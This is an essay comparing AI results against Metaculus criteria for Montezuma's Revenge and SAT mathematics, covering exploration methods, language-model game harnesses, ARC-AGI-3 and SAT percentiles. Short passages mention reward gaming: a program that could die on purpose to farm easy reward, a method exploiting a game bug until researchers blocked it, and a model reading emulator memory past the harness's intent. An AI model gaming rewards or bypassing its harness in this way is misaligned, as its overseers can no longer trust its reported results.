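Another way to detect novelty is to have a neural network predict something and give the program a bonus when the prediction is wrong. Networks predict best on examples like those in their training, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar place. The next screen is an obvious thing to predict, but this creates what researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Static on a television is always unpredictable, so a program rewarded for prediction errors could watch it forever.

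Burda and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, avoided this by asking for a prediction that has nothing to do with what happens next. Their method, random network distillation or RND, works as follows:

1. Create a neural network with random weights, and never change it. This is the target network $f$, which turns each screen $x$ into a meaningless list of numbers.
2. Train a second network $\hat f$ to produce the same list from the same screen, using the screens that the program meets as it plays.
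3. Pay a bonus equal to the remaining error, $\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\|^2$.

The target always gives the same answer for the same screen, so chance events no longer make the correct answer unpredictable. The error then depends mostly on how many similar screens the second network has trained on. But Mhammedi and Cohan, two Google researchers who later used RND as a component, acknowledge that it can keep treating random-looking images as new.

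In one recorded game, the bonus rose sharply when the explorer lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. It rose most when the explorer first took the torch, after passing through 17 rooms and opening two doors.

The team also changed how the program treats the end of a game. Normally the program counts only the reward it can still earn before the game ends. This discourages a risky jump towards a secret room, because dying cuts off all future reward. But a curious human player whose character dies loses only the time it takes to get back. So the team counted novelty bonuses from future games too, but points only from the current one. If points from future games had also counted, the program could have collected an easy reward near the start, died on purpose, and repeated this indefinitely.

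The best RND program often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. The RND paper describes it as the first program to beat average human performance on this game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The program came out in October 2018, a little earlier than forecasters had expected such an advance. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017) had closed that August with an estimate of June 2019.

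However, most of the team's experiments ran for 1.97 billion frames, which is about 9,100 hours, or more than a year of play without a break. This was split across 128 copies of the game running in parallel for only about 71 hours each, but the total was 91 times the Metaculus allowance.

The RND experiments also show why a high score is different from thorough exploration. When the team withheld points and rewarded only novelty, the program still found more than half of the rooms, and 21 in one run. Its best score was 6,700 in four of the five runs. The best score with pseudo-counts was about the same, and came from a program that had learned to travel through 15 rooms. A player can return to familiar rooms for points, or visit many rooms and collect very little. Metaculus counts rooms, while most papers report scores first.

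### Agent57

In 2020 DeepMind combined several of these ideas in Agent57, named after the 57 Atari games in a standard benchmark. It was the first program to score above the human baseline on all 57. It uses two measures of novelty. An RND-style error tracks what is new over all of training, and a separate memory, cleared at the start of each game, tracks what is new in the current game. Because of the second measure, the program still earns a novelty reward for crossing the level again in a new game, even if it has visited every room before.

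Agent57 also learns a range of playing styles, from mostly seeking novelty to mostly seeking points. Another component tracks how well each style has been doing and chooses one for the next game. This is useful because Atari games vary so much, and a novelty bonus big enough for Montezuma's Revenge may distract the program in a game where points are easy to find.

The method learns extremely slowly. According to Carlson, Agent57 and its predecessor, Never Give Up, trained on tens of billions of frames, and even ten billion is more than five years of continuous play. The extra experience didn't lead to an especially high score on this game. A later version, MEME, averaged 9,429 points, compared with 8,152 for RND.

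### Learning from a demonstration

Other researchers gave their programs an example to follow. One DeepMind group turned YouTube recordings of people playing into a series of checkpoints and rewarded its program for reaching them in order. This gave the program frequent rewards in a game that has very few.

Salimans and Chen needed only a single demonstration. They saved the state of the game at points along it and used these as starting positions, rather than having the program copy the demonstrator's moves. The program started just before the end of the demonstration and played from there until it could reliably earn at least as many points as the demonstrator had. They then moved the starting position back a little, and repeated this until the program was playing from the beginning.

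In the invented example of 20 choices, the first stage leaves only one choice before the key, so random play succeeds one time in three. The next stage leaves two choices, but the program has already learned the last one. Because it has only one new choice to learn at each stage, even hundreds of attempts per stage add up to thousands in total instead of billions. In their simple environment, Salimans and Chen found that with this method the running time grew with the square of the distance between rewards instead of exponentially. On Montezuma's Revenge, their program scored 74,500 points, the highest score published by then.

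OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* distinguishes exploration, which is finding a series of actions that leads to a reward, from learning, which is remembering those actions and adapting them to slightly different situations. The method relies on the demonstration for most of the exploration. The score of 74,500 is good evidence that a program can learn to play the game very well, but it doesn't show that the program could have found its way through the rooms on its own.

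### Go-Explore

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and co-workers described in a 2019 paper, finds its own demonstrations. It addresses a weakness in novelty bonuses that its inventors called detachment. Suppose the program explores partway down two new corridors. By the time it finishes one, it may have used up the bonus near the entrance of the other, leaving no bonus to lead it back to the part it hasn't seen.

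Go-Explore prevents this by keeping a list of every place it has reached:

1. **Archive.** Divide the possible states of the game into cells, so that similar states share a cell. For each cell, store the best route to it that the program has found.
2. **Return.** Choose a cell and go straight back to it by loading a saved copy of the game. The program favours cells that it has rarely visited or chosen, and cells next to a gap in the archive.
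3. **Explore.** Take random actions from there for a fixed number of steps, and add any new cells to the archive. Repeat from step 2.
4. **Robustify.** Use the best routes as demonstrations, and train a neural network on them with Salimans and Chen's backward method.

Random play works much better here than it did for DQN, because it only has to get from one cell to a nearby one. The program keeps whatever progress it has made, so it never needs to make 20 lucky choices in a row.

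The cells depend on how much the researcher tells the program about the game. In the version without domain knowledge, similar-looking screens share a cell. The other version defines cells by facts about the game, such as the room the explorer is in and the keys he holds. A researcher has to decide that these facts matter, then read them from the game's memory or write code that finds them on the screen. Using them makes exploration easier, but some of the understanding then comes from the researcher.

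Carlson provides some evidence of how much such hints can help. He gave a modified Go-Explore extra information about nearby doors and whether the explorer was holding a key. Over 200 pairs of runs, its median score was 36,000, compared with 31,400 for ordinary Go-Explore. Most of the gain came from giving priority to doors and keys. He didn't test the same hints on an otherwise unmodified Go-Explore, so they may not account for the whole gain. Both versions also already used cells built on knowledge of the game.

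Without domain knowledge, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points. In Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), 35 people forecast the best score that a program without domain knowledge would achieve by 14 February 2023. They made their forecasts between February and April 2021, and their median was 1.08 million. The question resolved at 43,791, so nobody had improved on Go-Explore. This may be due as much to how few researchers were still working on the game as to how hard it was.

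### Saved games and sticky actions

People objected to Go-Explore's use of saved games because a human player can't load one after every mistake. A robot in a real building can't go back to an earlier moment either. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) defend the practice in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*. They accept that going back to an arbitrary state is often impractical on physical machines, but point out that much of modern reinforcement learning takes place in simulators, where it is easy. Their program also needs saved games only during training and plays without them afterward.

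That is a fair defence of the research method, but it doesn't help much with the Metaculus criterion, which specifies "standard controls", because loading a saved state isn't a joystick action. Loading also makes training look shorter than it would be for a player. If a cell is 500 decisions from the start and the program explores for 100 decisions after returning to it, each attempt takes 100 decisions with a saved state and 600 if the program has to walk there. Someone who wanted the "equivalent" of real-time play would probably have to count the 500 decisions spent walking.

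The other objection was that the Atari 2600 has no real randomness. The same actions at the same moments always produce the same game, so a program can get a high score by memorising a list of button presses without looking at the screen. Researchers now usually prevent this with sticky actions, which means that at each step there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one. If a memorised plan had 20 changes of action, all of them would happen on time in only about one attempt in 300.

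Go-Explore searched for routes with sticky actions switched off, and only the trained network from step 4 had to cope with them. Critics could say that the hardest part was done in an easier version of the game. Go-Explore's inventors replied that a solution found in the easy version is still useful if the final program can play the hard one. The Metaculus criterion doesn't mention sticky actions, so a program could apparently pass with them switched off.

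### Results from 2025 and 2026

Mhammedi and Cohan report by far the highest scores among methods that use no domain knowledge. Their method, Go-With-Uncertainty, uses sticky actions from the beginning and doesn't divide the game into cells. It runs many copies of the game side by side, in four groups. Each copy picks a random action and mostly repeats it for 3 to 20 steps. When the explorer dies in one copy, that copy restarts from the position of the best surviving copy in its group. The best copy is the one with the most points, and ties go to the copy whose screen is most novel by the RND measure. If every copy in a group dies, each goes back to a randomly chosen earlier position. At intervals, the whole group moves to the position of its best member.

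Over 100 runs of at most 400 million frames each, the best routes scored an average of 98,249 points. Programs trained on these routes with the backward method averaged 196,312, more than four times Go-Explore's 43,791. The worst of ten training runs averaged 130,501. Exploration failed without the novelty measure, so random play and saved games alone are not enough.

This still takes far more playing time than the limit allows. One exploration run of 400 million frames takes 1,852 hours, and each trained program learned from the routes of ten such runs. The training used far more frames than the exploration. The method also prioritizes points over new rooms, and the researchers had to add a rule to stop it from exploiting a bug they had discovered in the game. For these reasons too, a very high score should not be treated as proof of thorough exploration.

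*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tries to speed up learning without saved games by reviving an older idea, rewarding the program for how much its predictions improve instead of how wrong they are. Static on a television never becomes more predictable, so it earns no reward. The new method played at a non-trivial level within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. A re-implementation of Never Give Up had scored no points after 50 million. If each step lasts the usual four frames, 20 million steps is 370 hours of play, and non-trivial play falls far short of seeing every room.

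Carlson gives the clearest figures on rooms, from rerunning Go-Explore in 2026 as a baseline for his own method. His runs used saved games, cells based on domain knowledge and no sticky actions, with a limit of 60 million frames. Go-Explore found the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of 50 runs. The successful runs took a median of 42 million frames, or 194 hours of game time, to find it.

Carlson's own addition looks for holes in the explored area, meaning unvisited space surrounded by visited places, and sends the program back to the edge of each hole to look for a way in. He tried it at two scales. Inside single rooms, the holes were only platforms and walls, which the explorer can't enter. This version still reached the fifth room after 0.69 million frames instead of 0.99 million, but the advantage had faded by two million frames. It found the last room in 60% of runs, with a median of 43 million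 frames. The other version looked for whole rooms that the program had surrounded but not entered. It found one in only 7 of 100 runs, and although the program then usually got into the room sooner, its scores were no better than Go-Explore's.

### Which results meet the criterion?

| Result | Rooms found | Score | Frames | Hours of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus limit | 24 | – | 21.6 million | 100 |
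| DQN (2015) | – | 0 | 200 million | 926 |
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 15 | up to 6,600, after 100 million frames | 50 million | 231 |
| RND (2018) | often 22 | 8,152 | 1.97 billion | about 9,100 |
| Go-Explore, rerun by Carlson (2026) | 24 in 62% of runs | 31,400 (median) | 42 million to the last room (median) | 194 |
| Go-With-Uncertainty, exploration only (2026) | – | 98,249 | 400 million | 1,852 |

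Carlson's rerun is the closest to passing. It meets the room condition in most runs but takes about twice the time limit. Since 42 million is a median, some runs may have taken fewer than 21.6 million frames. But those runs would still have used saved games and information about the game that a player doesn't see, and their totals would leave out the frames needed to walk back to each cell. RND is much closer to what the question's author described, because it learned from the screen and played with ordinary actions, but it took about 90 times too long and usually missed two rooms.

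It is unclear whether the requirement to "explore all 24 rooms" means that a system has to visit them all in a single game. RND's researchers counted the rooms a program had found over all of its training, and Carlson counted the rooms in the archive. Someone who wanted proof that the program had learned the level might reasonably ask for one continuous game, which would be a harder test.

### What human players already know

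A person who sees the opening room for the first time recognises a key and a locked door, and guesses that the key opens the door. The skull looks dangerous and the ladders look climbable. Before touching the joystick, the player has a rough plan for the whole sequence of moves to the first reward. A program that starts with no knowledge of the world has to discover each of these facts by trial and error, and it can't learn what the key is for until it happens to reach the key.

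In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues at Berkeley measured how much this knowledge helps people. They had people play a simple platform game similar to Montezuma's Revenge, then changed its appearance to remove one kind of clue at a time. For example, they replaced recognisable objects with meaningless patterns, or made things that behaved alike look different. People finished the original in about two minutes but took more than 20 on some of the altered versions. General expectations were especially important, such as the assumption that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look the same behave the same way.

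So the comparison between a tester's two hours of practice and RND's 9,100 hours reflects prior experience as well as learning speed. The tester had decades of experience with ladders, keys and other games, which the two hours don't include. If the 100-hour limit is meant to test how quickly a system learns from experience, a program that starts with no prior experience faces a harder test than any human player has taken.

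The limit does, however, allow a system to use knowledge it already has. As of November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) expected a program to learn the game in under 30 minutes by 29 April 2026. Half an hour is 108,000 frames, and Carlson's programs, despite all their advantages, took more than six times as long to reach the fifth room. The forecasters may have been thinking of language models, which have been trained on text about keys and doors and probably about this game too.

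## Can a general-purpose model play Montezuma's Revenge?

A video from September 2026 reportedly shows GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, playing Montezuma's Revenge through its third level. In a test published a year earlier, the older GPT-4o scored no points. If the video is what it appears to be, a general-purpose model can now play the game well. That alone wouldn't meet the Metaculus criterion, which also sets conditions on what the player sees, how long it practises and which rooms it explores.

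### From screenshots to joystick moves

The learning programs that mastered the game learned it from scratch, adjusting their networks as they played. A vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input, is normally trained before the game begins. Playing does not change the model, so any new information from the game must be kept in the text and images it receives at each turn. The model also needs a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

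Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AtariBench*, describe a harness that they deliberately kept simple:

1. The harness sends the model the rules of the game, the current screen and a record of earlier turns.
2. The model replies with a short written thought and a list of one to ten joystick actions.
3. The harness runs the game just long enough to carry out the list, at ten actions a second, and then pauses it.
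4. The harness adds the resulting screens to the record, with a line of text if the player scored or lost a life, and starts again from step 1.

The record contains the last three turns and up to three turns with an important event, such as scoring points or losing a life. The model has no memory of other turns. This matters in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to remember a locked door several rooms back, though it may not matter in a shooting game.

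Step 3 includes a pause because large models answer slowly and Atari games move fast. In Assault, one of the games Fu's team used, an enemy shot hits the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears. Without the pause, the player would often die before the model finished its reply.

Pausing removes the need for quick reactions, but the model still has to get its timing right. A list of ten actions covers a full second, and the model sees no new screens until that second is over. To jump over a rolling skull, it has to work out from earlier screens which way the skull is moving and how fast, then put the jump at the right place in the list. Sending only one or two actions at a time makes this easier but takes many more turns.

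### GPT-4o and the key

Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested GPT-4o on seven Atari games known for rare rewards. In the prompt, they gave it four screens and a list of the available actions, and asked which action to take to beat the game, without explaining the rules or the goal. The screens were six time steps apart to make movement easier to see.

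The researchers compared GPT-4o with human players and with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, at three points in Rainbow's training. The hours below are calculated assuming the usual four frames per step.

| Game | GPT-4o, no practice | Rainbow, about 5 hours | Rainbow, about 46 hours | Rainbow, about 463 hours | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 50 | 544 | 4,753 |
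| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 199 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Pitfall | −158 | −26 | −7 | −7 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o recognised that it should get the key, but it repeatedly failed the jumps and climbs needed to reach it. Sasso and colleagues call this the "knowing–doing gap". The same thing happened in Pitfall, where the model recognised that it had to jump over the pit but couldn't time the jump. It did much better in Freeway, where moving up is nearly always right, and in Gravitar, where it decided to fire at an enemy and immediately earned 250 points.

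Rainbow's figures show that this comparison is weak evidence about the effects of long practice. Rainbow averaged only 50 points, half the value of the first key, after using nearly half of the Metaculus allowance. GPT-4o had no practice, and its prompt included no notes from earlier attempts. The test measured how well a model plays a game without practice, so it doesn't show whether the model can learn one, which is the Metaculus criterion.

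A model that knows the goal may still explore poorly. In another experiment, Sasso's team hid a reward on a five-by-five grid and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early versions of Gemini to find it. The models often returned to squares they had already searched, even when the prompt told them to use a record of where they had been. A conventional learning program eventually solved the task. These language models are now old, but the task was also far simpler than exploring the game's 24-room pyramid.

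An informal test from January 2025 points to the same weakness in control. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, the blogger koratkar (2025) tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser by looking at the screen. Montezuma's Revenge itself looked too hard for it, so the blogger used another model to write a simplified platform game with similar puzzles and easily visible objects. Operator worked out how to use a grappling tool that the instructions barely described. Then it got stuck on a ladder, apparently because it couldn't see that it was slowly climbing. It finished the game after several hints, including one to keep pressing "up".

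The blogger concluded that Operator met the original intention of the Montezuma's Revenge criterion, even though it couldn't handle the game's graphics or make the precise movements the game requires. I think this gives Operator too much credit, because seeing and moving are part of what the criterion tests. A version of the game that removes both difficulties, played with help from a person, tests only planning.

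### AtariBench

In a broader and more recent study, Fu and colleagues tested nine models on 20 Atari games: three of Google's Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smaller Mini version, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the Chinese models GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.1. Some models appeared in several settings, such as low and high reasoning effort. Each setting got ten 30-second runs on every game. If the player ran out of lives early, the game restarted and the clock kept going.

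Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks, and random play was consistently near the bottom. But the researchers also found ready-made reinforcement-learning programs for 16 of the games, each trained on only one game, and these ranked first on 14. Their advantage comes partly from that practice, since the general-purpose models had only the written rules and what they saw during a run.

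To find out what was going wrong, the researchers tested 11 model settings with multiple-choice questions about short sequences of screens from real runs. On questions about a single screen, such as how many fish are visible, accuracy ranged from 61% to 100%. On questions about movement, such as whether a target is heading left or right, it ranged from 47% to 74%. Some of the movement questions offered only two or three answers, so the lower scores may not be much better than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the single-screen questions right at both effort levels, but only 60% of the movement questions at high effort and 69% at low effort. Extra reasoning didn't help overall for most of the models in this test.

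Models also confused the past with the present. In Freeway, GPT-5.4 said a blue car was still to the chicken's right after the car had crossed to the left. The prompt included earlier screens in which the car was on the right. When the researchers retested a set of mistakes about position, 39% recurred if the model was given the full record and 11% if it was given only the current screen. So a longer record can make a model worse at reading the current screen, which is a problem in Montezuma's Revenge because the game requires both memory and accurate perception.

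In the most extreme failure, Gemini 2.5 Flash did nothing on about 49% of its later turns in Breakout when the harness kept the whole run in the prompt, compared with under 1% when it kept a short record instead. Written feedback also had mixed effects. A note that it had lost a life helped Gemini infer that it should serve a new ball, but GPT-5.4 Mini kept firing upward in Assault because of an earlier note that doing so had scored.

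Montezuma's Revenge is not among the 20 games. Fu's team wanted games whose controls and scoring a person could work out from a 30-second clip after reading the rules, so they excluded games with sparse feedback. They applied this rule somewhat loosely and included Time Pilot, Tennis and Freeway, whose rewards they classify as sparse. Still, the first key in Montezuma's Revenge is far from the start, and a 30-second run would leave little time to see the rest of the pyramid.

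It is hard to say whether AtariBench makes Montezuma's Revenge look too difficult or too easy for these models. More than half of AtariBench's games are shooters, in which threats arrive constantly, whereas a player in Montezuma's Revenge can usually wait on a safe platform and watch a skull go back and forth. But exploration is most of the difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge, and exploration failures were rare in AtariBench, as you'd expect when the prompt explains the goal and points come quickly.

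### Astra's run

Fu and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. If it played through the third level, it would be far ahead of what their results or GPT-4o's score of zero suggest. A single bad jump kills the explorer, so a model that completes three levels must have largely overcome the difficulty of carrying out what it knows it should do, at least when the game is paused while it thinks.

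But a screen recording can't show what other input the model received, whether someone reloaded a saved game after a mistake, or what the prompt said about the route. Without a full log and a description of the harness, the video is evidence that Astra can get through the game under some conditions, but nobody could use it to check whether the run met the conditions that Metaculus sets.

Astra's run through Portal shows why these details matter. In this 2007 puzzle game, the player moves through rooms by creating linked openings in walls. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes the set-up, which an enthusiast called CozyBlaze built and published. The game stayed paused while Astra thought, then ran while the harness carried out the inputs Astra had chosen. Astra received the player's position as well as screenshots. It made 3,336 tool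 calls, which would have cost about $571 at OpenAI's list prices. About two hours of play took about 24 hours in total.

The Portal run was impressive. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus had expected an AI agent to win the sequel, Portal 2, on its first run around May 2029. But CozyBlaze warned against treating the Portal run as a benchmark, and the same caution applies to a single video of Montezuma's Revenge, because we can't learn from one success how often the model fails.

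Astra's play was uneven in a longer Minecraft test by the evaluation company Vals AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, Astra got further in 141 hours than any other AI system had. Then an explosion destroyed its best equipment and its bed, and it did little but farm potatoes for the next several hours. According to its notes, it also had some trouble seeing. One note was a reminder that a tall green thing was sugarcane and not a creeper, the monster that explodes.

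### What the criterion requires

The criterion requires the system to "learn" the game. RND clearly learned, because it improved as it played. A single successful run by a finished model is harder to interpret. The model might work out the dangers as it meets them and keep notes, which most people would call learning. Or it might already know the route from the maps and walkthroughs that players have had four decades to publish. PlayGround.ru's *GPT-6 Astra самостоятельно прошла Portal без помощи человека*, a Russian report on the Portal run, raises the same concern about that game, which is also old and well documented.

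The criterion doesn't forbid prior knowledge. It once limited the number of SAT exams in the training data but never set a similar limit for the game. Reading about a game is arguably a normal way to learn it, since many children in 1984 got past a hard room by looking it up in a magazine. However, the 100-hour cap makes little sense if the model can learn the game before the clock starts. A series of attempts would be better evidence than a single run. If the model dies repeatedly in a room at first, writes down why, and later gets through the room reliably, it has learned something from playing.

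The phrase "just visual inputs" is stricter. The position data in CozyBlaze's harness would probably break this rule, because the model wouldn't have to find the player on the screen. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* describes a more extreme case. Astra showed considerable skill in completing the game's starting zone in 40 minutes, but it never saw an image. It read the server's messages, took quest locations from the server's files, and wrote a program to plan its routes. An Atari emulator likewise stores the explorer's position and the current room in memory, so a capable model with access to a computer could read them directly unless the harness prevents it.

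AtariBench's written notes about points and lost lives are a milder case. A strict reader would exclude them, although the programs in the reinforcement-learning experiments also received the points as numbers. The criterion also requires "standard controls". A list of joystick actions meets that requirement as long as the harness doesn't also let the model use saved games.

"Real-time play" is better read as time on the game's own clock, because the criterion refers to the "equivalent" of 100 hours. That wording seems to have been written for programs that play faster than real time, but it works equally well for a model that plays slower. On this reading, pauses don't count, and a run through three levels should fit easily within 100 hours. If the phrase instead means that the system must keep up with the game as it runs, no paused run qualifies, however short.

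The 100-hour limit could matter after all if it includes pauses, because at the pace of the Portal run, 100 hours of real time would contain only about eight hours of play. Playing for a full 100 hours at that pace would take Astra 50 days and cost about $28,600. A company could afford that, but the price would discourage an enthusiast, so the public evidence is more likely to consist of single runs than of long practice.

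The last condition is to "explore all 24 rooms", and reaching the third level doesn't prove that the model has done this. TASVideos' *Montezuma's Revenge*, a guide to the Commodore 64 version, explains that each pyramid ends at a treasure room at the bottom. A player who finds a direct way down can miss other rooms. In an extreme example, a speedrun on the same site skips most of each pyramid by using a bug to climb through the air. The Atari version differs in some details, but a sensible player who wants to finish the level still has no reason to visit every side room. Someone checking the video would have to list the rooms that appear in it. If a few were missing, the developer could tell the model to visit them in another run, so this is probably the easiest gap to close.

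### Games that nobody has written about

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests models on unfamiliar games, so there is no walkthrough to remember. It places a model in small, abstract game worlds without instructions. The model has to experiment to work out the rules, decide what the goal might be and plan a way to reach it. People can solve all of the worlds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a semi-private set, which offers some protection against contamination, though developers can still train on the public examples.

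Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. Astra can then reuse earlier work instead of reconstructing it from notes.

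| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, so they slightly understate the effect of the harness. At high effort, changing the harness added 45 points. More reasoning raised scores a lot with the Standard harness but barely changed them with the other. It also made the Standard runs cheaper, at about $26,000 for maximum effort compared with $48,000 for medium, because Astra needed fewer actions to solve the games.

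Fortune (2026) reported a Standard score of 66% on launch day, not 62.7%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, which may explain the difference. On either figure, Astra was well ahead of the earlier models Fortune lists. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%.

Critics quoted the lower score because the Provider Adapter harness depends on OpenAI's own technology. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the harness as inaccessible to rival developers. That is a good reason to prefer the Standard score when comparing companies' models, but a weaker one when asking what Astra can do. As Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out, a person also remembers what they have just tried. The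 Metaculus question is about a system, which can include its memory. I would therefore accept the higher score as evidence that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, provided that the harness contains no hints about the games.

The way Astra played supports this. ARC Prize observed it reducing each unfamiliar world to a compact set of logical rules and tracking the situation in its own shorthand. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. A model that had only memorised solutions to other games couldn't do this in new ones.

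However, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test the timing that GPT-4o failed at in Montezuma's Revenge, because its worlds are turn-based and nothing moves while the player thinks. ARC Prize also cautions that solving such closed, predictable puzzles doesn't prove AGI. A version of Montezuma's Revenge with the keys, doors and ladders moved would test both learning and timing, because a memorised map would be useless and the model would still have to time its jumps over the skulls. Getting through 24 rearranged rooms within 100 hours of play, using only the screen, would be much better evidence of learning than completing the original three levels.

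## What does an SAT score say about a machine?

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, above the Metaculus criterion of about 600. GPT-4 still didn't meet the criterion, because OpenAI gave it the questions as text rather than as images of the exam pages. A current model would very probably pass with images too. It is less clear what a pass would tell us, because the SAT is meant to show whether students are ready for college, and a machine can do well on it without the other abilities that students with good scores usually have.

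### How a score becomes a percentile

A student's raw score on the paper SAT is the number of questions answered correctly. College Board, the organisation that runs the exam, converts it to a scaled score between 200 and 800. The conversion corrects for slight differences in difficulty between versions of the exam, so a 600 takes a few more right answers on an easy version than on a hard one. Wrong answers don't lower the score, according to College Board's *SAT Understanding Scores* (2017). Before the exam changed in March 2016, each wrong answer took off a fraction of a point.

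A percentile is the percentage of a comparison group who scored the same or lower, so it depends on who is in the group. College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles* uses two groups. One is recent graduates who took the SAT, and the other represents all US students in grades 11 and 12, including those who never take it.

| Mathematics score | Percentile among SAT takers | Percentile among all US students |
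|---|---|---|
| 570 | 69 | 73 |
| 580 | 71 | 76 |
| 590 | 73 | 79 |
| 600 | 75 | 81 |
| 630 | 81 | 87 |
| 700 | 91 | 95 |

The Metaculus criterion equates a score of 600 with the 75th percentile in 2016, which fits the percentiles for SAT takers. If "human students" meant all students, 580 would be enough to reach the 75th percentile.

College Board's *SAT Percentile Ranks* (2013) had already put 600 at the 75th percentile. But in 2013 College Board counted only students with a lower score, whereas it now includes those with the same score. By the old rule, 600 would be at the 73rd percentile today. College Board's *Total Group Profile Report* (2015) gives 590 as the 75th percentile because the student three-quarters of the way up the ranking scored 590. The next possible score, 600, was also at the 75th percentile by the 2013 rule, since the report's counts show that 75.2% of that year's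 students scored below it.

These differences of 10 or 20 points are smaller than the exam's margin of error. College Board reports a range of 30 points on either side of a section score, to show how much the score would probably vary if the student took another version of the test. For a score of 600, the range is 570 to 630, or the 69th to the 81st percentile among SAT takers. So a machine that scored 600 on one version wouldn't clearly have passed, but one that scored 700 would have.

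For comparison, students in 2015 who had studied calculus averaged 599. The exam covers algebra, data analysis, and some geometry and trigonometry, but not calculus.

### What the images add

A system that receives only images has to read the questions before it can solve them, and small marks matter more in mathematics than in prose. If it misses that the 3 in $2x^3$ is raised, it will solve a different problem. It has to see how far a fraction bar extends to tell $\frac{x+1}{2}$ from $x+\frac{1}{2}$, which use the same symbols. It also has to match each figure to its question, and some information may appear only in the figure, such as a small square marking a right angle.

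*MathDoc* (2026) tests this kind of reading on noisy images of mathematics exam papers, including some illegible questions that a system should decline to transcribe. It doesn't grade copied figures by how much they overlap with the originals, because two figures can overlap only moderately and mean the same thing, while a copy that looks almost perfect can lack the one element the problem depends on. Clean scans of an official SAT would be easier to read than these papers.

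### School exams before GPT-4

The first system to solve unaltered SAT geometry questions was GeoS, which Seo, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2015) described in *Solving Geometry Problems*. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Translate the question's text into candidate logical statements, such as "AB is perpendicular to CD", each with a confidence score.
2. Find the lines, circles and labels in the diagram.
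3. Choose the set of statements that best covers the text and agrees with the diagram.
4. Pass these statements to a geometry solver, which works out which answer fits them.

GeoS got 49% on official SAT questions and 61% on practice questions. The official questions had five options and a quarter-point penalty for each wrong answer, so random guessing would have scored zero on average. GeoS could read diagrams, which the Metaculus criterion requires, but it could only solve plane geometry problems.

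The Todai Robot Project was more ambitious. The mathematician Noriko Arai and Japan's National Institute of Informatics started it in 2011 to build a system that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam by 2021. In 2016 their system scored 525 out of 950 on a mock version of the national exam, above the average for human candidates. It also solved four of the six problems on a mock of the university's own mathematics paper. Arai gave up the goal of admission that year, mainly because the system's reading comprehension was too weak. The project also used different programs for different subjects, an arrangement that the "unified" clause on Metaculus excludes.

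In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), Clark, Etzioni and colleagues reported that Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, scored over 90% on eighth-grade science questions and 83% on twelfth-grade ones. Much of the improvement over earlier systems came from language models, as it did on Winograd schemas. However, Aristo was tested only on multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

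### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

People usually cite the results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI didn't train the models specially for the exams. The prompt contained worked answers to similarly formatted questions, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing its answer. If a question had a figure, the prompt included it, but models without vision got the word "IMAGE" and a meaningless file name instead.

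| Model | Input | SAT mathematics | OpenAI's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text only | 590 | about 70th |
| GPT-4 without vision | Text only | 690 | about 89th |
| GPT-4 | Text and figures | 700 | about 89th |

GPT-4 answered 51 of 58 questions correctly, a score of 710 on OpenAI's conversion chart. But four of the questions seemed to be in its training data, and it got all four right. Without them, its estimated score was 700. OpenAI reported whichever score was lower.

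GPT-4 scored only 10 points lower without the figures, so it could evidently answer most of the test from the text. The harder part of the Metaculus image condition may therefore be transcribing the page, which OpenAI did for the model. OpenAI's contamination table labels all 58 questions as multiple choice, but the real section includes some that require students to produce their own answers.

GPT-3.5 scored 590, 10 points below the criterion's example. By today's percentiles, 590 is just below the threshold among SAT takers but above it among all US students. So even setting aside the image condition, whether this 2022 model reached the required level depends on the comparison group.

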